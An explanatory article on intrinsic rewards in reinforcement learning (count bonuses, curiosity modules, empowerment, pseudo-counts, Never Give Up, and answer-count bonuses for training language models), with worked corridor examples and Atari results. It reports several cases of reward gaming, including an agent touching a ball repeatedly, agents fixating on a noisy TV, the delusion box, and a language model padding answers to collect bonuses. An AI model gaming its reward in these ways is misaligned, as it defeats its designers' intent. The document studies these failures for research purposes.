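# Curiosity, novelty bonuses and empowerment as training objectives: what they reward and whether they make agents keep their options open

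## Rewards, histories and what a goal can be about

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points in a video game. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also trained programs on rewards that aren't tied to any particular task. Novelty bonuses reward a program for reaching rarely visited places. Curiosity rewards are given for observations that the program fails to predict or learns something from. Empowerment rewards a program for being where its actions can still make a large difference. Researchers mostly use these rewards to get programs to explore, but the rewards also bear on whether an agent that maximised one of them would keep its options open and, if so, whether it would value the options themselves or only what they lead to.

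### A corridor of five rooms

The learner is the *agent* and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. For example, the environment might be a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5. The state is the room the agent occupies. The actions are left, right and stay, and moving into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is choosing among the three actions at random.

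A set-up is a *Markov decision process* if the agent can see the state and the next state depends only on the current state and action, perhaps with some chance involved. The corridor qualifies, because going right from room 2 leads to room 3 however the agent got to room 2. To complete the example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every time step it spends in room 5 and 0 for every time step in the other rooms.

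An agent that looks beyond the next step needs some way of adding up rewards. The standard way is the *discounted return*,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that starts in room 1, walks straight to room 5 and stays there collects about 6.56. If it dawdles for two steps first, it collects about 5.31. An *optimal* policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats, and an agent that follows such a policy is a perfect maximiser of the reward.

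The choice of $\gamma$ can change which way the agent moves. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example similar to the corridor, a line of five cells where the only reward is 1 for entering the cell at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent has a reason to move towards the reward only when it is right next to it. With $\gamma = 1$, both directions are equally good from the middle cell, since the agent can always reach the reward eventually. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prefers the shortest path. Murphy also interprets discounting by $\gamma$ as assuming a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step.

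The agent in the corridor always knows which room it is in, but a robot in a maze may see only the wall in front of it, and many places can produce the same view. Such an agent has to rely on its *history*, the full sequence of its actions and observations so far.

### Why reward anything but the task

An agent can learn from a reward only after encountering it. This is easy in the corridor, where an agent choosing actions at random takes 30 steps on average to get from room 1 to room 5. If every action other than "right" sent the agent back to room 1, the average would rise to 120 steps. With fifty rooms instead of five, it would rise to roughly $4 \times 10^{23}$, and in practice the agent would never see a reward to learn from.

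Real benchmarks are somewhat like this. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent moves between rooms and collects keys, torches and other objects. The agent gets a reward only when it finds an object or reaches a room's exit, which takes a long and specific sequence of actions. Occasional random moves, the usual simple method of exploration, almost never produce such a sequence.

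A designer could add small rewards by hand for each step in the right direction. Aubret and colleagues point out that this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong. A designer who rewards a robot for getting nearer to its destination along the shortest route must already have solved the navigation problem. As an example of how such rewards go wrong, Murphy describes a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

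An *intrinsic reward* is one that the designer computes from the agent's own experience or abilities, not from success at an outside task. It needs no hints about the task, so the same formula can serve in a maze, a video game or a robot arm. Aubret and colleagues compare a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting with one who does it to get a good grade. They add that "intrinsic" refers to the reason for acting, not to whether the signal comes from inside or outside the learner.

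The older of the idea's two main roots is the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 published a technical report in Munich, *Adaptive confidence and adaptive curiosity*, and a conference paper on giving neural controllers curiosity and boredom. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on fruit flies, cites both. According to the short history in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), early versions of curiosity rewarded surprise, meaning the error of a predictive model that the agent learns as it goes. Pure noise stays surprising forever, so later versions rewarded the model's improvement instead.

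The other root is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. According to Aubret and colleagues, the question was whether an organism would behave in ways that help it survive if it followed some local measure, one it could use without waiting to find out whether it dies. The proposed measure was the organism's influence over what it will later observe. Money, social rank and a well-fed body all increase the number of things a creature can bring about. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) contrasts a curious agent, which gathers observations that improve its model of the environment, with an empowered one, which heads for the parts of the environment it can control.

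Rewards based on how often the agent has visited each state fall between these two. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts the field by what the designer has to compute: the agent's predictions, the distribution of states it has visited, or the relation between its choices and their outcomes. Unlike a curiosity reward, a reward based on the distribution of visited states can keep an agent moving through places whose workings it already predicts perfectly.

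### The same room, two payments

A *state-based* reward, also called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action. The reward of 1 in room 5 is state-based, and a table with one row for each room could describe the whole reward.

Replace it with a novelty bonus. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use a standard form in which an observation earns

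$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has made that observation before. Suppose the agent walks from room 1 to room 2 and on to room 3. It has never seen room 3, so the bonus is 1. It then shuttles between rooms 2 and 3. On its fourth arrival in room 3 the bonus is $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. The agent stood in room 2 both times and took the same action both times, and it landed in the same room. No table of rooms and actions can contain both payments. The bonus is *history-dependent*, or non-Markovian.

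Novelty bonuses usually shrink as the agent grows familiar with a state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds this pattern in bonuses based on visit counts, on prediction error and on a related method that uses a randomly initialised network. It also warns that when a designer simply adds such a bonus to a task reward, the policy that maximises the sum may favour novelty over finishing the task.

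Empowerment is the exception, because it doesn't change with repeated visits. In one action, the agent can reach three rooms from room 3 but only two from room 1, where "left" and "stay" both leave it in place. Empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable rooms, which is about 1.58 bits for room 3 and 1 bit for room 1. An agent that has to learn the corridor's layout will revise its estimates of these values, but the values themselves stay the same.

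This complicates one common way of distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. By that test alone, empowerment would be extrinsic, but it counts as intrinsic because it measures the agent's abilities. History-dependence is a separate property, which ordinary task rewards can also have. Murphy mentions a *Minecraft* agent whose task is to shear a sheep for wool. A single frame is often not enough to tell whether the agent has succeeded, so its designers compute the reward from a sequence of recent frames.

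### States, observations and actions

An agent receives rewards one step at a time, but a goal can rank things larger than a single step. The kind of thing a goal ranks is its *goal domain*, and three domains matter here.

A goal over *states* ranks ways the world can be at a moment, such as being in room 5. A goal over *observation histories* ranks whole sequences of what the agent sees. An example is "have seen both ends of the corridor", which no single room satisfies. A goal over *action-observation histories* can also rank sequences differently when the observations are the same and only the actions differ. In room 1, pushing left and staying put produce the same observation, so only this third kind of goal can rank one above the other.

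The domains differ greatly in size. After four moves from room 1, the agent can be in any of 5 rooms. It can have seen 35 different sequences of rooms and produced 81 different sequences of actions and rooms. In theorems about optimal agents, the tendency to keep options open depends on this choice of domain.

Ranking observations can differ from ranking states when sensors can go wrong. If an agent can jam its room-number sensor so that it always reads 5, and its goal ranks observation histories, then jamming the sensor is as good as walking to room 5. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discusses a general version, the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau, a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal is a condition on its observations would use the box, though Hibbard notes that their arguments fall short of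 full proofs. To address the problem, he proposes that the agent infer a model of its environment from its history and then score the modelled environment. As an example, he cannot see or hear his dogs, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and therefore judges that they are reasonably happy. Such a goal ranks states, although it takes the whole action-observation history as its input because the model depends on that history.

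Hibbard's framework can express all of these goals. It gives the agent a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every history of actions and observations. A reinforcement learner is the special case that scores a history by its latest reward. A knowledge-seeking agent, in one definition by Orseau and Ring, gives higher scores to histories to which it had assigned low probability.

It follows that a state-based reward, summed over time, already is a utility function over histories:

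$$U(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Under a state-based reward, each step adds its own term to the total, regardless of what happened at the other steps. Suppose an agent starts in room 3 of a five-room corridor and makes two round trips of equal length, each to one end and back. If its goal is to have seen both ends, the second trip should go to room 5 when the first went to room 1, and vice versa. But the reward for the second trip depends only on that trip's rooms, actions and timing. If going right is the better second trip after a first trip to the left, it is also better after a first trip to the right. No assignment of rewards to rooms and actions can therefore reproduce the goal's ranking, unless the designer enlarges the state to include a record of the past.

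Unrestricted utility functions over action-observation histories are at the other extreme, because they can fit any behaviour. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows this by taking any policy and setting $U(h, a) = 1$ if that policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores the maximum of 1 at every step, so it maximises $U$ perfectly. An agent that pushes against the wall of room 1 for ever therefore maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does the creature in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which just twitches on the ground. Calling an agent a maximiser of some such function predicts nothing about what it will do next. Predictions have to come from a restriction on the function. A novelty bonus depends on history but still yields predictions, because its formula is fixed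 before anyone observes the agent.

An agent values something as *final* if it values it for its own sake, and as *instrumental* if it values it for helping to reach something else. Suppose a prize appears in a random room of the corridor and vanishes after two moves. An agent waiting in room 3 can always reach it in time, while an agent waiting in room 1 can reach it three times out of five. An agent that cares only about the prize will wait in room 3 for instrumental reasons, and would leave for good if it learned that all future prizes will appear in room 1. An agent rewarded for empowerment would stay in room 3 even then.

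### Reward, maximiser and trained policy

People arguing about these rewards can easily confuse what a reward is given for, what an agent that maximised it perfectly would do, and what a policy trained on it ends up pursuing.

A reward's formula shows what it rewards, which often differs from what the designer hoped to encourage. It is harder to work out what a perfect maximiser would do, because it plans ahead and may find ways of earning the reward that nobody had in mind. Viteri and colleagues study perfect maximisers without considering how hard it is for a learning algorithm to find them. In one small environment, the perfect maximisers of several novelty, surprise and control rewards all fail to take the one action that would resolve the agent's uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how well such rewards work in training, where an agent may come across the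 missing evidence by chance.

In Murphy's formulation, a learning algorithm uses observations, actions and rewards to adjust the policy's parameters. The reward affects which parameters training produces, but the procedure doesn't require the trained policy to represent the reward or aim at it.

Suppose an agent trains on the novelty bonus in the corridor, over a long period and without discounting. An optimal policy visits the five rooms about equally often. Training might produce a policy that tracks where it has been and heads for the room it has visited least. It might equally produce one that walks until it hits a wall and then turns round, which needs only one bit of memory and earns nearly the same bonus. The two policies are hard to tell apart in the corridor, but in a building with side passages, only the first would explore them.

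## Rewards for rarely visited states

A *count bonus* gives the agent a reward of

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

for entering state $s$. Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has been there, including the current visit, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the task reward. With $\beta = 1$ this is the novelty bonus from the corridor example. A designer can also count pairs of states and actions and pay $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. The corridor has 15 such pairs. One of them is pushing left against the wall of room 1, which earns the full bonus the first time although the agent goes nowhere.

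The bonus uses a square root because an estimate based on $N$ samples typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent knows least about what its actions lead to. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm by Strehl and Littman that adds $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the estimated reward whenever it computes the value of an action. This algorithm has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of optimal behaviour. The paper also cites Kolter and Ng's result that bonuses that shrink as fast as $1/N$ cannot give such a guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

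### Ten steps in the corridor

Suppose the agent starts in room 1, which counts as its first visit. There is no task reward, and $\beta = 1$. At each step the agent goes wherever the next bonus is highest. It breaks ties by moving rather than staying, then by keeping its direction.

| Step | Room entered | Visits to it so far | Bonus | Best next room | Bonus there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 |
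| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 4 or 5 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 or 5 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 or 2 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 or 3 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 4 | 0.58 |

The agent is in room 2 after steps 1, 7 and 9. Its best next room is room 3 after step 1 and room 1 after step 7, and the two are tied after step 9. The ten bonuses add up to 7.98. An agent that planned ahead would get 8.11 by staying in room 5 for a second step before turning back, because a second visit at that point requires no extra walking.

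The bonus depends only on how many times the agent has visited a room, so a dead end and a junction give the same bonus after the same number of visits. An agent that plans ahead may still prefer the junction because it leads to unvisited rooms.

### Counting images that never repeat

In a video game the agent sees images instead of room numbers. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels, and one moving enemy can make it differ from every earlier frame. The agent sees nearly every image for the first time and earns the full bonus for it, so the bonus doesn't guide its exploration.

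Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a *pseudo-count*, which they obtain from a density model. This is a program that assigns a probability to each possible image, based on the images it has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability it assigns to an image $x$, and let $\rho'$ be the probability it would assign to $x$ after seeing $x$ once more. If the model worked by plain counting, $\rho$ would be the number of times $x$ had occurred divided by the total number of images. One more sighting would add 1 to both. Bellemare and colleagues therefore look for a pseudo-count $\hat N$ and a pseudo-total $\hat n$ that satisfy

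$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}.$$

The first equation gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $\hat N$ gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If the model counts visits, the formula returns the true count. After the ten steps above, the agent has made 11 visits, one of them to room 5, so $\rho = 1/11$, $\rho' = 2/12$ and $\hat N = 1$. The formula becomes useful with a model that generalises between similar images. If one more sighting raises an image's probability from 0.010 to 0.012, its pseudo-count is about 5, even if that exact image has never appeared. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0021, the pseudo-count is about 0.05 and the image is close to new.

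Bellemare and colleagues tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their agent waited for 250,000 frames, moved up for 250,000 frames, then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose roughly in line with the true count. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers but were in the same order. The agents they trained received a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is at most 0.5.

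Hashing is a simpler alternative. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) convert each image into a short code of ones and minus ones and count how often each code has occurred. Their basic version multiplies the image by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so similar images tend to share a code. If the code is too short, different places share a count, and if it is too long, every image is new again. Tang and colleagues also tried counting state-action pairs and found no significant gain, possibly because their policies were random enough to try most actions in a new state anyway.

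Neither method clearly beat the other. Hashing with codes from a trained network scored 5,214 on the game *Frostbite*, against 1,450 for pseudo-counts. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best hashing variant scored 238 and pseudo-counts scored 3,439. The designer chooses which states the agent counts as the same, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Lifelong and episodic novelty

Training usually consists of many *episodes*, each running from a starting position to a reset, such as the end of a game. A *lifelong* novelty bonus is based on visit counts from all episodes, while an *episodic* bonus uses only counts from the current one. After 10,000 visits to room 5, the lifelong bonus there is 0.01, but the episodic bonus is still 1 on the first arrival in each episode.

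A lifelong bonus can fade too early. Once a junction is familiar, the agent has little reason to return, even if it has never tried one of the passages beyond. An episodic bonus gives the agent a reason to return in every episode, but the bonus is just as large for a place the agent has seen in a thousand earlier episodes as for one it has never seen.

Whether lifelong or episodic bonuses work better depends on how much the episodes have in common. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) reports that the lifelong bonuses did poorly and the episodic one did well in Habitat, a photorealistic simulator of indoor spaces, where different episodes share little structure. A combination of the two was more robust in that comparison, although on some tasks it did worse than the better single bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the layout is always the same, and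 *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) reports that an episodic memory alone cannot solve the game.

### The Never Give Up agent

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combine both kinds of novelty in one agent. It computes its intrinsic reward as follows.

1. At the start of each episode, the agent empties its episodic memory.
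2. At each step, a neural network $f$ turns the current image $x_t$ into a short vector. Badia and colleagues train $f$ to work out which action the agent took between two consecutive images, so $f$ has little reason to keep details that the agent's actions don't affect.
3. The agent finds the ten vectors $f_i$ in memory that are nearest to $f(x_t)$ and computes

$$r^{\text{episodic}}_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(f(x_t), f_i)} + 0.001}.$$

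The similarity $K$ is 1 for identical vectors and about 0.001 for vectors at the typical distance between neighbours, so the sum acts as a soft visit count.

4. The agent multiplies this by a lifelong novelty factor, which it restricts to values between 1 and 5. The factor comes from random network distillation, a method based on prediction error.
5. The agent adds the new vector to its memory.

If all ten neighbours are at the typical distance, the episodic reward is about 10. It drops to about 1 if one of them is an exact match, and to about 0.3 if all ten are. As a place becomes familiar over many episodes, the lifelong factor falls to 1 and stays there, which leaves the episodic reward unchanged, so the agent keeps exploring.

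That creates a new problem, because an agent that never stops exploring may never settle down to play well. Badia and colleagues solve it by training 32 policies at once in a single network. Policy $i$ learns from the reward

$$r_t = r^{\text{game}}_t + \beta_i\, r^{\text{intrinsic}}_t,$$

where $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_{31} = 0.3$. Most of the other weights lie close to one of these two values: $\beta_{10}$ is about 0.01 and $\beta_{20}$ about 0.29. The network receives the choice of policy as an input. To turn off exploration, the designer selects policy 0, which learns only from the game's own score but shares what the network has learned from the other 31. The network also receives its latest intrinsic reward and keeps a memory of the episode, since it could not predict a history-dependent reward from the current image alone.

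A maze experiment shows why step 2 matters. Each episode had a new maze of 21 × 21 squares whose walls changed colour at random at every time step, and there was no task reward. Two agents used the same formula for novelty and differed only in $f$, which determined what counted as the same place. With the trained $f$, the agent explored each branch as far as it could before backtracking. With an untrained $f$, it learned to avoid the walls, which would have ended the episode, but otherwise could just move back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours made every image look new.

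### Montezuma's Revenge and the other games

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for these bonuses. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and on to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder. The thesis *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, an early deep-learning agent that explored only by making occasional random moves, scored 0 after 200 million frames. It also describes an agent with a novelty bonus that learned to fetch the key, but after a few episodes followed the novelty rewards in the opposite direction.

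Using pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent consistently reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run scored 6,600 points. Later agents completed the level with about 14,000 points. The largest improvement came from Go-Explore, which returns to promising places it has already found and explores from there. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that it quadrupled the previous best score.

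These agents also differed in other ways, including their learning algorithms and amount of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, put several bonuses into the same agent, Rainbow, and trained each version for 200 million frames. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, random network distillation and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the same agent scored with occasional random moves instead of a bonus. On six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did not visibly improve scores, and on one of them, *Gravitar*, random moves did significantly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by a similar amount on others.

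Taïga and colleagues then found that neither tuning the bonuses on other games nor training for a billion frames changed the result. Their earlier *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) suggests why: the "hard" games were labelled that way because DQN failed at them, and stronger agents no longer did. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports that DreamerV2, an agent with no explicit exploration method, about matched one of the curiosity bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found little difference between bonuses on the standard game, although its count-based bonus beat random network distillation when the controls became less reliable.

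Never Give Up is a partial exception. It trained on 35 billion frames, 175 times as many as Rainbow in the main comparison, but Badia and colleagues also gave its base agent the same amount of training without a bonus.

| Game | Human | Base agent, no bonus | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,400 | 13,300 | 14,100 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,800 | 2,300 | 10,400 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,500 | −3.5 | 8,400 |
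| *Private Eye* | 69,600 | 32,500 | 100,000 |
| *Solaris* | 12,300 | 6,000 | 4,900 |
| *Venture* | 1,200 | 2,000 | 1,700 |

The gains are large on three games and small or negative on the others. The gap on *Private Eye* looks bigger than it is, because beyond 40,000 points the game has only two large rewards left, each worth about 30,000. On games with frequent rewards, the bonus could lower scores sharply. A version with a single exploring policy scored −9.4 on *Pong*, where the base agent scored 20.9. The full agent, which could switch to its policy with zero bonus, scored 19.6. Its successor, Agent57, learned which policy to use at each stage of training, and according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), it beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

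The Atari evidence indicates that novelty bonuses help a lot in games where rewards are so rare that random moves never find them, but that there are fewer such games than early results on *Montezuma's Revenge* suggested.

### Counting a language model's answers

Since 2025, researchers have used similar bonuses to train language models. In one common set-up, a model writes out its reasoning for a mathematics question and earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that training on this reward alone narrows the range of answers the model tries, even on questions it has not yet solved. Over a long run, the model being trained solved fewer of the training questions than the original model did with the same number of sampled answers.

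Counting whole texts would be hopeless, because almost no text occurs twice. But the original model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many attempts. Song and colleagues therefore count answers and add a bonus proportional to

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ during training. A model could collect this bonus by attaching odd answers to its usual reasoning. To prevent such hacking, they let the bonus change only the reasoning and not the choice of answer that follows it.

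The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the theory behind the square root fits this task badly. A player has to pull a slot machine many times to estimate its average payout, but a wrong answer is wrong every time, so the model learns nothing by repeating it. They therefore tried subtracting a baseline from the bonus, either its average over the other answers in the same batch or a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus while its count is below 4 and a penalty once it is above 4.

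They also tried a penalty with no long-term memory. The model answers each question eight times per round, and an answer's penalty grows with how often it occurs among those eight. The table gives the percentage of test questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B solved at the end of training on the harder of the two main datasets, averaged over three runs. With 32 tries, a question counts as solved if any answer is correct.

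| Training | Llama, 1 try | Llama, 32 tries | Qwen, 1 try | Qwen, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain count bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Minus batch average | 22.1 | 37.2 | 40.7 | 60.3 |
| Minus constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Repetition penalty | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

Subtracting a constant gave the best results with one try, but the gains were only a few percentage points, and several differences at 32 tries were within the spread between runs.

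The count bonus and the repetition penalty differ in much the same way as lifelong and episodic novelty. The count bonus counts only answers from earlier rounds, so a model that maximised it could give the same rare answer eight times in one round. Minimising repetition within a round would still allow a model to give the same eight distinct wrong answers in every round. Song and colleagues describe both failures as possible in principle, and the two methods seemed to complement each other in their experiments.

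Counting answers works only for tasks with a small set of checkable answers, and Song and colleagues tested it only on single questions, not on longer interactions. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists alternatives others have tried, including random network distillation and novelty scores based on a text's meaning or the model's internal activations. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses "elliptical" bonuses, which represent each response as a vector and are larger when few earlier vectors pointed in a similar direction. If each distinct response had a direction entirely its own, the bonus would again be $1/\sqrt{N}$.

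## Rewards for failed predictions

In *prediction-error curiosity*, the agent learns a *forward model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The agent's reward is the size of the model's error, whereas a count bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere.

Curiosity rewards and count bonuses differ when the model generalises. Suppose an agent has learned in rooms 1 to 10 of a long corridor that "right" adds one to the room number. When it first enters room 11, it gets the full count bonus but no curiosity reward, because its model predicted the move correctly. Conversely, an agent that has been in a room a thousand times still earns a curiosity reward there if its model keeps getting something wrong.

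### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

In a video game, the forward model would have to predict images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict the pixels of every leaf, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps getting rewarded for watching leaves that don't affect it. They want the reward to depend only on things that the agent controls or that can affect it, such as another driver's car.

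Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module computes the reward as follows.

1. An encoder network $\phi$ turns the current image $s_t$ and the next image $s_{t+1}$ into vectors of 288 numbers each.
2. An *inverse model* looks at both vectors and guesses which action $a_t$ the agent took between them. Like Never Give Up's encoder, this one learns from the errors in these guesses and has no reason to keep details that don't help.
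3. A forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next vector, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
4. The agent's reward is the squared error of this prediction, with a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2.$$

5. Training adjusts the forward model to make this error smaller and the policy to make it larger.

Because of step 5, the policy has to keep finding new things that the forward model gets wrong. Once it finds one, the model starts learning from the new examples and the reward there shrinks. The reward depends on the two images, the action, and the current encoder and forward model, which reflect everything the agent has seen. Like a count bonus, it therefore depends on the agent's history.

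Pathak and colleagues tested the module on a nine-room map in the game *Doom*, where the only task reward is 1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to reach the vest, while the curious agent learned to reach it reliably. From 350 steps away, the curious agent got a perfect score in two of its three runs. A version that predicted raw pixels succeeded from the shorter distance but failed from the longer one. When white noise covered 40% of the image, it did much worse even at the shorter distance, while the full module still got a perfect score.

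Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no task reward. It got through more than 30% of the first level, up to a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. When they moved this agent to the third level and continued training it on curiosity alone, the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. The agent couldn't get past a certain point and could already predict everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy degenerated. They loosely compare this to boredom.

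### A television with ten channels

An agent can also find a source of reward that never runs out. Suppose room 3 of the five-room corridor has a television, and a fourth action, "watch", shows one of ten equally likely channels. The reward is the *surprise*, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. The best possible model gives each channel a probability of 1/10, so watching yields $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits, at every step.

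The corridor is learnable. If the model starts by giving all five rooms the same probability, the agent gets $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits, the first time it tries a move. If one try is enough to learn the move, the agent gets nothing for repeating it. There are 15 combinations of room and move, so the whole corridor can yield at most 34.8 bits. The television yields more than that in 11 steps. A perfect maximiser that starts in room 3 would watch television from the first step and never leave, because no move yields more than 2.32 bits. If the television were a coin, which yields 1 bit per toss, the agent would try some unfamiliar moves first, then return to the coin and stay there.

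This *noisy TV problem* also arises if we measure surprise by squared error instead of in bits. The best forecast is then 0.1 for every channel, and the error is $0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9$ every time. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that, in general, even with a perfect model, the expected reward for a step is the entropy of its outcome, meaning the average surprise. The agent will therefore look for the most random outcomes it can find. They add that errors can persist in the same way without true randomness if the model is too simple, learns badly or lacks some relevant information.

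The Intrinsic Curiosity Module has some protection against a television that changes channels by itself, because the picture gives no clue to what the agent did. It has less protection against a television with a remote control. If the picture changes only when the agent presses the button, the change reveals the action, so training can push the encoder to represent the channel, but the forward model cannot predict which channel comes next.

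Burda and colleagues created this situation in a nine-room maze with a reward for reaching the last room. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but with it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

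*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes the module as assuming a noise floor of zero. If it subtracted the television's unavoidable 3.32 bits, watching would bring no reward, but the agent would have to estimate that floor. The older remedy is to reward learning progress instead of error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version of that remedy and describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. A designer can also give some bonuses in a form that removes the gain from staying at the television.

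### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues wanted to know what agents do when curiosity is their only reward. They trained agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robotics tasks and two mazes. The researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents.

Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. Normally an agent receives this signal and counts no rewards beyond that point. Since a squared prediction error is never negative, an agent with the signal has a reason to stay alive whatever it is curious about. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score. They note that earlier experiments without task rewards had neglected the signal's effect.

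Agents that used the encoder from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose encoder had fixed random weights did so in 70%. (The study's appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the game score.

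In *Breakout*, each broken brick makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent collects points as a by-product. The *Mario* agent, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in two-player *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator. According to OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, the agent also tried to prolong the game against the built-in opponent rather than win. OpenAI also reports that in *Bowling* the agent did better than agents trained on a clipped version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes unpredictably after a strike.

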